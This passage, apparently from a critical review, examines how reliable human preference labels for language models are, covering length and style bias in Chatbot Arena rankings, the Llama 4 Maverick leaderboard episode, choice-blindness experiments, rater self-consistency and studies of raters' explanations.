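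LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then normalises the differences to make the weights comparable.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it often does, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of the time.

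The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models that had shared sixth place ended up anywhere from fourth to 18th. With so many models tied or nearly tied, a small change in score can move a model several places. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although the post's introduction describes it as rising substantially.

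The four features don't cover every difference between these models. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined votes between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to GPT-4o mini's lists and line breaks, but also to Claude's tendency to refuse requests. Style control leaves any direct penalty for refusals in Claude's score, which seems reasonable because a needless refusal is a failure of substance.

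Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found similar patterns on its own chat platform. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), responses 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing response had a win rate of 20%, and those 2,000 tokens longer had a win rate of 67%. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Adjusting for formatting alone moved o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

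### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 the operators of the ranking, by then called LMArena, criticised Meta for entering a special version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. They said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published over 2,000 of the votes for public review, added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking and promised to update their policies.

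Meta disclosed in its launch announcement, also quoted by Willison, that a score of 1417 came from "an experimental chat version". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, that version reached second place, but many users assumed it was the same as the public release. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by AiNews, a Meta spokesperson called the version "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena".

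The Decoder (2025) reported that, in the published votes, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version did much worse, and a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found it in 32nd place. The advertised score was therefore a poor guide to how people would rate the model they could download. However, the difference doesn't measure the effect of style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways.

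Around the same time, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* noted that recent models seemed more expressive. It extended style control to the number of emojis and to emotional tone, measured on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Style adjustment has since become more central to the ranking. A copy of the spring 2025 table on Hugging Face lists the adjusted rank in a separate column. A preview of Grok-3 ranks first without the adjustment and third with it. By August 2025, the adjusted version appears to have been the default for ordinary chat. That month, the operators announced in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* that the web search ranking would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects there.

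Arena's 2026 data release includes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In May 2026, Arena added regression terms for two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model answered earlier in the conversation. Since September 2025, a model that Arena tested anonymously before release has kept a "preliminary" tag until it receives enough votes after release.

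### Changing the text or adjusting the votes

Reversing the lengths changes what raters see, so a change in their choices must come from something in the new text or from inconsistency in the raters. Arena's regression relies only on correlations between style and votes, so it can attribute the effect of real quality to style when the two go together.

Suppose voters care only about content, and one model's answers average one unit longer than its rival's because they cover more. The model wins 60% of the votes, a lead of 0.41 in strength. Suppose also that the regression gives length a weight of 0.25, because longer answers tend to be fuller across the whole dataset. Adjusting for length cuts the model's lead to 0.16, or a 54% chance of winning at equal length. The model loses more than half its lead because its answers were fuller, even though length itself won it no votes.

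When LMSYS left length out of its regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers usually have more lists, so the higher weight presumably included some of the effect of length. The weight for length could likewise include some of the effect of completeness, which isn't in the regression. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena similarly acknowledges that a positive tone may go with better answers.

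Loading time is an even clearer example. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, although few people enjoy waiting. It suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. Models that reason at length before answering are slower, and the reasoning versions of Claude did better than the ordinary versions on harder prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and may have removed some credit for better answers.

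A regression can also remove too little of the length effect. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the higher-quality document 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. Yang and colleagues found no clear evidence that a bigger gap made the higher-quality document more likely to win. This analysis alone would have missed the length effect that appeared when the researchers reversed the lengths. The lawyers may have responded to which document was longer rather than to how much longer it was. Arena's formula would partly miss such a response because it gives more weight to bigger proportional differences.

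Arena has an advantage because the stronger model in a pair doesn't always give the longer answer. It also has far more votes than the 300 that Yang and colleagues collected, on prompts that its visitors chose. But an adjustment that uses one average weight for length across many kinds of prompt will probably be wrong for some of them. A long answer may suit someone who wants a contract summarised but not someone who wants a synonym. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Trials with edited answers, which researchers also use to test reward models, could show where the regression corrects too much or too little.

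### Whether style is a fair reason to prefer an answer

Preferring an answer for its style is often reasonable, although the discussion so far assumes it is a problem. Clear headings help people find the step they need, and a kind tone can matter more than detail to someone who is upset. LMSYS wrote in its original post that people care about how an answer is expressed as well as what it contains. Arena now lists tone, formatting and emotional resonance among the components of human preference. If five people agree that an answer is easier to read, they are probably right, and readability is part of what they wanted.

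The lawyers' experiment also supports this view. An experienced lawyer helped the researchers refine the documents' formatting to match what senior lawyers expect, and the experts who wrote the rubrics awarded points for structure and style as well as substance. A disorganised memo takes longer to read, even if every sentence is correct.

Style may matter even more in ordinary conversation. On Scale AI's platform, coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%, while small talk, open questions and requests for writing were common. In small talk, there may be little to judge apart from tone. Arena's text voters also judge answers to their own prompts, so they often know better than an outside expert what they wanted. Removing the effect of style from their votes could therefore favour answers that people don't want to read.

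Whether agreement about style is a mistake depends on what the label is later used to measure. If a company wants to know which chatbot its customers will enjoy using, the unadjusted votes are close to the right measure. If it wants to know which chatbot gives correct tax advice, the same votes could mislead it, even though no voter did anything wrong. Meta's announcement used the score of 1417 to support a claim about performance relative to cost, which voters who liked long, cheerful answers had not been asked to judge.

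A rater may prefer a well-organised answer because it is easier to use, or because good organisation seems like a sign that the content is correct. Training a model to produce long, tidy answers can make that sign less reliable, even if the tidiness still makes them easier to use. Neither reversing the lengths nor adjusting the votes can show which reason a voter had.

Some raters give presentation more weight than it should have for most uses of their labels. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. That ranking may be acceptable to someone who wants pleasant prose, but a developer who used it to train a medical assistant would be rewarding the wrong answers.

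Publishing both rankings, as Arena does, lets readers choose the one that suits their purpose, but neither is a pure measure of substance. The adjusted votes still come from people who may not have checked the facts, and still reflect cues that the regression leaves out, such as the assertive tone that led crowd workers to miss errors. A law firm choosing a drafting tool would have the same problem with its lawyers' choices. It could use them to predict which documents its partners are likely to prefer after two minutes of reading, but not which ones would hold up when opposing counsel checks the citations.

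## Whether a rater's choice survives a swap or a repeated question

Yang and colleagues tested the lawyers' preferences by changing the documents. Researchers can also keep the responses the same and test how firmly a rater holds a choice. They can pretend that the rater picked the other response, or ask the same question again later. Neither test needs an answer key, so both work on open-ended prompts.

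### Telling raters that they chose the other response

In 2005 Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the faces and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and some gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the same thing with preference labels. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic described in 2022. After half of the choices, workers saw a new page that presented one response as the one they had chosen and asked them why. On four of these ten pages, it was the response they had rejected. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and let the other 91% pass.

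Wu also sorted the justifications by which response they described. Language models did the first sorting, followed by a manual check.

| Justification | Swaps | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Describes the response the worker chose | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Describes the response on the page | 42 | 21.0% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
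| Too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the 42 swaps where the justification described the response on the page, the worker compared two answers about why Lucifer is known as the "morning star". The worker chose an answer that traced the name to Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning sky. The page then showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer himself as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker called this information "specific and accurate", relying on a detail that appeared only in the rejected answer. Both answers mention something bright in the sky, so a worker who remembered only that much would have had little reason to suspect a swap.

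### How much a missed swap reveals

Wu takes the result as evidence that preference labels depend on how researchers ask for them. But Wu never asked the workers to choose again. A worker who picked the Venus answer because it was correct, and would have picked it again the next day, could still have trusted a page that misreported the choice. Missing a swap shows that the worker didn't check the page against their memory. Wu would have to show the same pair again to find out whether the first choice had a basis, and the paper lists such a test as future work.

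The justifications suggest that many of the choices had a basis. Of the 111 justifications that matched one of the two responses, 69 described the one the worker had originally chosen. These workers may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, or written from memory without reading the page properly. Either way, they remembered something specific about the response they preferred. Workers clearly defended the rejected text in only 21% of the swaps, a much less striking figure than 91%.

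Some workers also noticed swaps that they didn't report at the time. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly said that the page showed the wrong response, so criticising that response wasn't enough. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether raters notice a swap without saying so, because a labelling platform collects only the label. In ordinary labelling, though, the platform has already stored the correct label, and nobody swaps it. Missed swaps would matter if software recorded choices wrongly and developers relied on raters to notice. Recording errors do happen, and Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly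 half of the examples.

The design also made the swaps easy to miss. The justification page didn't show the two responses side by side or the letter of the chosen one, so workers had to rely on memory. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both responses visible.

The responses were short and came from early language models, and many pairs may have been nearly tied. The workers agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A rater who barely prefers one response has little to remember about the choice. The experiment would be a better test of judgements of substance if it included pairs in which the rater had caught a serious error in one response.

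Wu's 95% confidence interval for missed swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, is calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent, but each person faced four. All 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 missed every swap. If each swap had had the same 9% chance of detection, only about 34 people would have missed all four, so some people were probably more alert than others. Treating each person as a single unit widens the interval to roughly 85% to 97%. The sample is therefore large enough to support the main result, that most swaps would go unreported in this setting, but 50 crowd workers are not enough to show how often professional raters would miss them.

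Wu cites an older experiment that is closer to the problem of shared surface cues. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson reported that people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. The participants agreed far more than chance would predict, although the pairs did not differ in quality. Repeating the question with the stockings in the same places could easily have produced the same preference.

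### Earlier findings on repeated and rephrased questions

Language technology researchers have rarely asked the same rater the same question twice. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves, more than half of them about machine translation. Most of the studies seem to have repeated items within a single session, when raters may remember their first answer. Two earlier studies varied the interval between repeats, one from a week to a month and the other from minutes to days. In both, raters contradicted themselves more often as the interval grew.

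Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen crowd workers label the same 200 items twice, two weeks apart, across four tasks that included spotting offensive language and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The workers gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases. Rates for individual workers ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless people don't explain the inconsistency.

Two different workers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time, which is not much lower than the rate at which workers agreed with themselves. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore have been each person's own inconsistency. But the researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so self-agreement would probably be higher on ordinary items. None of the tasks asked which of two responses was better, and 14 of the 30 people who started didn't finish.

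Changing the form of the question can change the result too. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had crowd workers judge 500 pairs of responses. Some scored each response separately from 1 to 7, while others compared the two directly and could call them equal. The scores and comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

Most of the mismatches between scores and comparisons involved a tie under one method and a preference under the other. The two methods favoured opposite responses in only 14.2% of pairs. Different people gave the scores and the comparisons, so the experiment can't show that any rater contradicted themselves.

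Bansal and colleagues also checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called the pair equal, and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule gives 63.1% agreement between the scores and the comparisons, so switching methods produced about as much disagreement as asking another person the same question. The method may still have had an effect, because the scores and comparisons each combined three workers' answers, which should have made them steadier than one worker's.

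Length doesn't seem to explain the mismatches. The preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words, although this doesn't rule out a preference for longer responses on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

### Four types of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues start from the problem, long known to survey researchers, that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In 1964 Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that looked almost random.

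Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four types, each of which calls for a different response from the people running the project:

| Type | Where the answer comes from | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
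| Measurement artefact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read properly | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, they propose the four consistency tests mentioned earlier: repeating an item, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses and comparing answers to related items. For a choice between two responses, the consistency score is the share of repeats on which the rater gives the same answer. On a 100-point scale, they suggest counting scores within 15 points of each other as the same.

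A rater's answer that changes over time suggests a non-attitude, and one that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference. An answer that changes with the order suggests low effort, and contradictory answers to related items suggest that the rater has no coherent position. These signs can be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater with no opinion and a rater with a very unstable one can give identical ratings.

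A basic version of the first test is cheap. For a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving at least 20 other items before each repeat and giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeats. That many repeats is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank raters precisely. A rater who would repeat 75% of their choices in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 repeats.

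### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Few preference datasets include repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in PRISM. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how 1,500 people talked to language models, often about values and controversial topics, and rated the responses. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") scores of 10, 50 and 100.

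This was one of 44 cases in which a person gave different scores to an identical response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side each time. Four cases were measurement artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the user's own words. The remaining case was a genuine but unsettled preference.

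The 44 cases can't show how common such changes are, because the researchers selected them for having a gap of at least 15 points. The classification also depends heavily on judgement. The coders classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. But they had asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so they were very likely to classify a greeting that way.

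Some of the 44 cases in PRISM may be two identical responses from the same turn, which would be little evidence of whether a preference lasts. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants first rated answers from up to four models, then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. At each later turn, they rated two new responses from that model. If a participant wrote "thank you", the model could easily give the same reply twice. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions but don't report how far apart they were.

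The rating scale may have contributed as well. Participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which would be hard to hit on purpose. If the slider started in the middle, some people may not have moved it, and the "Hello" ratings could be partly a measurement artefact.

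### Why 19.9% and 56.4% appear in the same table

The 44 cases came from a wider search for similar items that the same person had rated more than once. In PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%). But according to the same table, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs.

The two figures probably describe different data. They could in principle describe the same data, because the pooled rate counts every pair equally, so a few consistent raters with many pairs can pull it well below the median rater's rate. But an appendix reports a repeat of the analysis with 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, close to the median rater's 56.4%. It also quotes an earlier draft in which only 26.55% of PRISM raters had any inconsistent pair. If that figure came from the 683 pairs, most raters had no inconsistencies there and the median rate would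 be zero.

The 19.9% and 56.4% figures therefore probably come from different sets of pairs, although Ghafouri and colleagues don't say so. Until they explain the difference, it is hard to rely on the claim that a typical PRISM rater contradicts themselves on more than half of similar items.

Another problem with the larger set is that contradictions don't become less common as the prompts become more alike, as they should if its pairs measured consistency. The rate is 54.0% for loosely similar prompts and 54.8% for identical ones. This may be because the set includes different responses to the same prompt, which PRISM participants routinely rated. A large gap between those scores would show that the rater preferred one response, which is what the dataset was supposed to record.

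### Rewording a harmful request

The evidence on wording is clearer. It comes from the dataset behind *PluriHarms* (2026), in which US-based raters rated how harmful prompts were on a 100-point scale. Because they were rating prompts rather than responses, the results apply only indirectly to preference labels.

Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In one pair, both prompts asked how to manipulate the boron in a nuclear reactor while disabling its safety systems, and one person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Across the three pairs, ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%.

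The result varied a lot between pairs. Only 5.0% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. This rose to 22.2% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app and 24.2% for the reactor prompts. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of the choices are debatable. The first security question specifies that the flaws won't be exploited, while the second asks for detailed steps, so a rater who scored them differently might not have been inconsistent.

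### Whether consistent raters are stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that consistent raters gave higher harm ratings. They divided the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random groups of the same rater's scores

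A ratio well below 1 means that a rater scored prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

But the prompts within a theme aren't repeats, and some are more harmful than others. A rater who distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations will have more varied scores, and so a higher inconsistency ratio, than one who gives them all 90.

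The top of the scale could also make strict raters look consistent. Suppose two people rank five serious prompts in the same order, but one is 30 points stricter. The lenient rater gives scores of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The strict rater would give 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130, but the scale stops at 100, so they give one 90 and four 100s. The variance is 250 for the lenient rater and 20 for the strict one, even though both see the same differences between the prompts.

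Dividing by the variance of random groups is meant to correct for how each person uses the scale, but it won't fully correct for this ceiling if those groups include milder prompts, on which the strict rater's scores still vary. Lenient raters would get a similar advantage on mild prompts, where their scores cluster at 0, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts. Nine of the 14 prompts in the search for similar pairs had average ratings above 50, so the ceiling may matter more than the floor, although those 14 weren't a random sample. Exact repeats of prompts from the middle of the scale would better test whether strict raters are really more consistent.

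The difference in strictness affects the final labels. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the inconsistent raters flips the result for 18.6% of prompts. However, the appendix gives 17 flips when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. Together, these 28 flips would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the reported figure combines them, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the result for only about 11% of prompts.

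They don't report how many labels would flip if they removed a random half of the raters, so some of these flips could be due to chance. The claimed shift of over 13 points in the average rating after filtering also seems too high, because 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. And even if consistent raters are stricter, that doesn't show that their ratings are right.

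### Whether the noise averages out

If raters' inconsistencies are random, collecting more labels should cancel them out. Raters in the repeat study by Abercrombie and colleagues agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time. In a task with two options, a rater with that level of self-agreement could be giving their usual answer about 85% of the time and the other answer the rest of the time. If five such raters have the same usual answer and vary independently, their majority will give it about 97% of the time. A developer who collects five labels per item would then have little reason to worry about this kind of inconsistency.

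Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some of the inconsistency is systematic. In their wording test, about the same share of raters changed their scores by more than 30 points on the security questions as on the reactor prompts. For the security questions, the changes nearly cancelled, leaving average ratings of 48.2 and 49.3 for the two versions. For the reactor prompts, more of the change went in one direction, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. A larger panel would measure that 15-point gap more precisely but would not remove it. This is only one pair of prompts, and some raters may have thought that maximising a reactor's power sounded less dangerous than ignoring its alarms.

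A more sophisticated version of the objection is that a statistical model could account for each rater's habits and each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist but argue that the four types of answer need different treatment. A better model of the noise can't recover a preference that the rater never had. That seems right for non-attitudes, but if the dataset contained enough reworded pairs, a model that includes each prompt's wording could estimate and remove an effect like the reactor effect.

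They argue that the inconsistencies aren't simply due to inattention, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and because they depend on content and wording. They also found almost no link between inconsistency and demographic or psychological traits, so a project couldn't screen out inconsistent raters by background.

This doesn't rule out occasional inattention. A person can pass an attention check and still rate a greeting carelessly because it is dull, which would also make inconsistency depend on content. The cause may not matter much to a developer, since careless ratings and non-attitudes both provide little information about the response. It matters more for the broader claim that people lack preferences about what models write.

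### Consistently choosing the longer response

A rater who always picks the longer response would pass all four consistency tests. The rater would make the same choice a month later, after a rewording that leaves the lengths alone, with the responses in reverse order, and on a related item. This rater might even catch Wu's swaps more often than a careful reader, because a change from a long answer to a short one is easy to notice.

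Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for validity, mainly because raters can interpret a criterion in their own way. The problem is worse with surface cues, because many raters can follow the same cue and so agree with each other as well as with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues propose sorting items by these two kinds of agreement, and associate high levels of both with straightforward items and good quality. If a panel judged only by length, nearly every item would fall into that group.

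Favouring consistent raters could therefore make the labels worse. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each rater's labels by a consistency score when training a reward model. In the invented example from earlier, the polish-led raters repeat their choices 82% of the time and the substance raters 58%, so the polish-led raters' labels would count about 1.4 times as much. A rater who always chose the longer response would score 100%, and their labels would count even more.

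## Whether raters who agree give the same reasons

Repeating a question can show that a rater sticks to a choice, but not why. To learn the reasons, researchers compare the explanations that raters give alongside their labels. They have done this closely for natural language inference, a simpler task than choosing between two chatbot answers. The rater reads a premise and a hypothesis, usually a sentence each, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

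### Sorting explanations by kind

*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used LiTEx, a scheme that sorts written explanations into eight categories. Six concern the texts: coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), syntax, word meaning, pragmatics (what a text implies without stating it), logical conflict and absence of mention. The other two, factual knowledge and inferential knowledge, cover what the reader brings from outside the texts.

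They applied the scheme to two datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI, in which the person who chose the label also wrote the explanation. A trained coder gave every explanation one category. The researchers then compared four raters from each dataset, on about 300 items from VariErr and 115 from LiveNLI. Category agreement on an item is the share of the six possible pairs of raters whose explanations fall into the same category. Text similarity is the average similarity in meaning between the explanations, computed from a language model's representations of them, on a scale where identical texts score 100.

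| How the four labels split | VariErr: share of items | VariErr: same category | VariErr: text similarity | LiveNLI: share of items | LiveNLI: same category | LiveNLI: text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 43.8% | 76% | 52.9 | 21.7% | 62% | 58.1 |
| Three to one | 28.9% | 60% | 52.8 | 34.8% | 56% | 54.5 |
| Two to two | 23.4% | 56% | 49.2 | 23.5% | 60% | 55.3 |
| Two, one and one | 3.9% | 50% | 48.2 | 20.0% | 54% | 53.6 |

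When all four raters chose the same label, they usually gave the same kind of reason. Two raters' explanations were of the same kind in 76% of pairs in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. If raters had picked categories at random, at their usual rates, only about 23% of pairs in VariErr and 18% in LiveNLI would have matched.

In LiveNLI, though, a shared label was a weak guide to a shared reason, because raters who disagreed gave the same kind of reason almost as often as raters who agreed. On each item in the bottom row, only one of the six pairs of raters shares a label. Even if that pair always gave the same kind of reason, the other five pairs must have done so at least 45% of the time to reach an average of 54%. This calculation assumes one label and one explanation per rater, and there are only 23 such items.

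One LiveNLI item shows that raters can choose the same label for different reasons, and different labels for similar reasons. In the premise, an author starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and about what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Three of the four raters chose contradiction. One of them argued that the author had given evidence for the hunches, so they were probably realistic. Another wrote only that the premise didn't call them unrealistic. The fourth rater also pointed to what the premise left out, but chose neutral.

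Missing information normally calls for a neutral label, so the rater who cited it for a contradiction probably made a mistake or understood the label differently. In a count of labels, that rater would appear to agree with someone who had a quite different argument and to disagree with someone who had noticed the same gap.

### How much the categories can show

The categories used to code raters' reasons sometimes separate reasons that are nearly identical. On one item, every rater agreed that "highly magnified" entails "amplified". One wrote that magnification is a form of amplification, which the coder filed under inferential knowledge. Another wrote that the two words mean the same thing, which the coder filed under word meaning.

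Coding categories can also merge different reasons. The third rater who chose contradiction for the hunches argued that people who plan to write about a topic usually know something about it. The coder put this argument in the same category as the argument from the author's evidence, although either could be wrong without affecting the other.

Some mismatches are coding noise. A second coder categorised 100 explanations from each dataset, and agreement with the first coder had a kappa of 0.83 for LiveNLI and 0.79 for VariErr. This implies that the two coders disagreed on the category of about 13% to 16% of explanations. The mismatch rates of 24% and 38% where raters chose the same label therefore probably overstate how often those raters had different kinds of reason.

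Hong and colleagues also found that raters who gave the same kind of reason agreed more on the label than raters who chose the same label agreed on the kind of reason. They conclude that reasoning varies more than labelling. But part of this gap probably comes from the scheme for classifying reasons. The category "absence of mention" mostly goes with the neutral label, so two raters who both cite it will usually choose the same label, while two raters who both choose neutral may give different kinds of reason.

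They also suggest, more tentatively, that shared categories reflect similar explanations better than shared labels do. The evidence for this is thin, because both measures put the four rows of the table in the same order in VariErr. The measures differ only in LiveNLI, where items with a two-to-two split have more matching categories and more similar texts than items with a three-to-one split.

People also have habits in how they explain things. In LiveNLI, one rater relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how recognisable such habits are in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*. They converted each of VariErr's labels and explanations into a list of numbers, subtracted the part that reflected the sentence pair, and trained classifiers to identify which of the four raters had written the annotation. Accuracy was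 56.5% from a single annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% from the average of 50 annotations by the same rater.

One explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a rater usually works, though a few dozen can reveal a pattern. That pattern may partly reflect wording, because the raters also differed in how long their explanations were and how often they used words like "might", and neither has much to do with why they chose a label.

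### Keeping the label but changing the reason

A rater can give the same label twice for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) had raters judge each hypothesis against a photo caption and later against the photo itself. Five raters judged each of 225 items both times. For 170 of the items, the researchers compared each rater's explanations of the two judgements, which gave 850 comparisons.

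| | Similar reason | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 explanations were presumably too short or vague to compare. When raters kept their label and the comparison was clear, their reason had changed 40% of the time. One rater chose contradiction from the caption because the girl was playing rather than learning a new program, then chose it again from the photo because her parents weren't there.

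These figures can't show how common such changes are in general, because Riedler and colleagues chose the 170 items whose pattern of disagreement changed when raters saw the photo. They left out 28 items where the spread of labels stayed the same, and raters probably kept their labels more often on those. They also left out 27 items where all five raters switched together from one label to another. A change of reason also doesn't mean that the rater was careless, since a photo contains evidence that a caption lacks.

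A repeat test that recorded only labels would count all 157 cases as consistent, even though the rater gave new reasons each time. The result concerns one person judging twice, so it is only indirect evidence about two people who agree.

### Which words different groups mark

Explanations in a rater's own words are hard to compare, so some researchers ask raters to mark the words that support their label. Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, did this with 744 crowd workers in six groups, defined by the US categories of Black, Latino and White and by age (under 36 or over 37). The workers judged whether product and film reviews were positive or negative, and answered multiple-choice common-sense questions. One worker from each group rated each item.

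The researchers compared the marked words only on the 522 of 1,243 items where all six raters chose the same label. On average, the words White raters marked still overlapped more with everyone else's, and those young Black raters marked overlapped less, especially on the reviews. Overlap was lowest for the common-sense questions. For example, two raters may agree that you would find a line of people outside at a bus depot, but one may mark "people standing" and the other "a line outside".

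Part of the group difference may come from how many words people mark. If one rater marks two words and another marks those two plus two more, their overlap score is 0.67 rather than 1, though both noticed the same evidence. Young Black raters marked 25% of the words in film reviews, the lowest share of any group. But they marked a typical share in the product reviews, where their overlap with others was also low, so the number of words marked can't be the whole explanation.

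Each item had only one rater per group, so the data also can't show whether two young Black raters would mark more similar words than a young Black rater and an older White one. The low overlap could come from greater variety within the group. The experiment does show that raters who all chose the same label could still differ systematically in the words they marked as evidence.

### What raters read before they choose a response

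*Tracing How Annotators Think* introduced PreferRead, a dataset of preference labels that also records how people read before they choose. Its 300 crowd workers saw blurred text and moved the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and ticked a reason after each choice. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which implies that two raters agreed on about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the agreements could therefore have been luck, with no shared reason behind them.

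The researchers compared how people read when they agreed and when they disagreed:

| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Going back to the prompt or a response | More common when raters agreed | 0.001 |
| Looping back and forth between the responses | More common when raters disagreed | 0.002 |
| Moves between sections | 2.42 when raters agreed, 2.56 when they disagreed | 0.001 |
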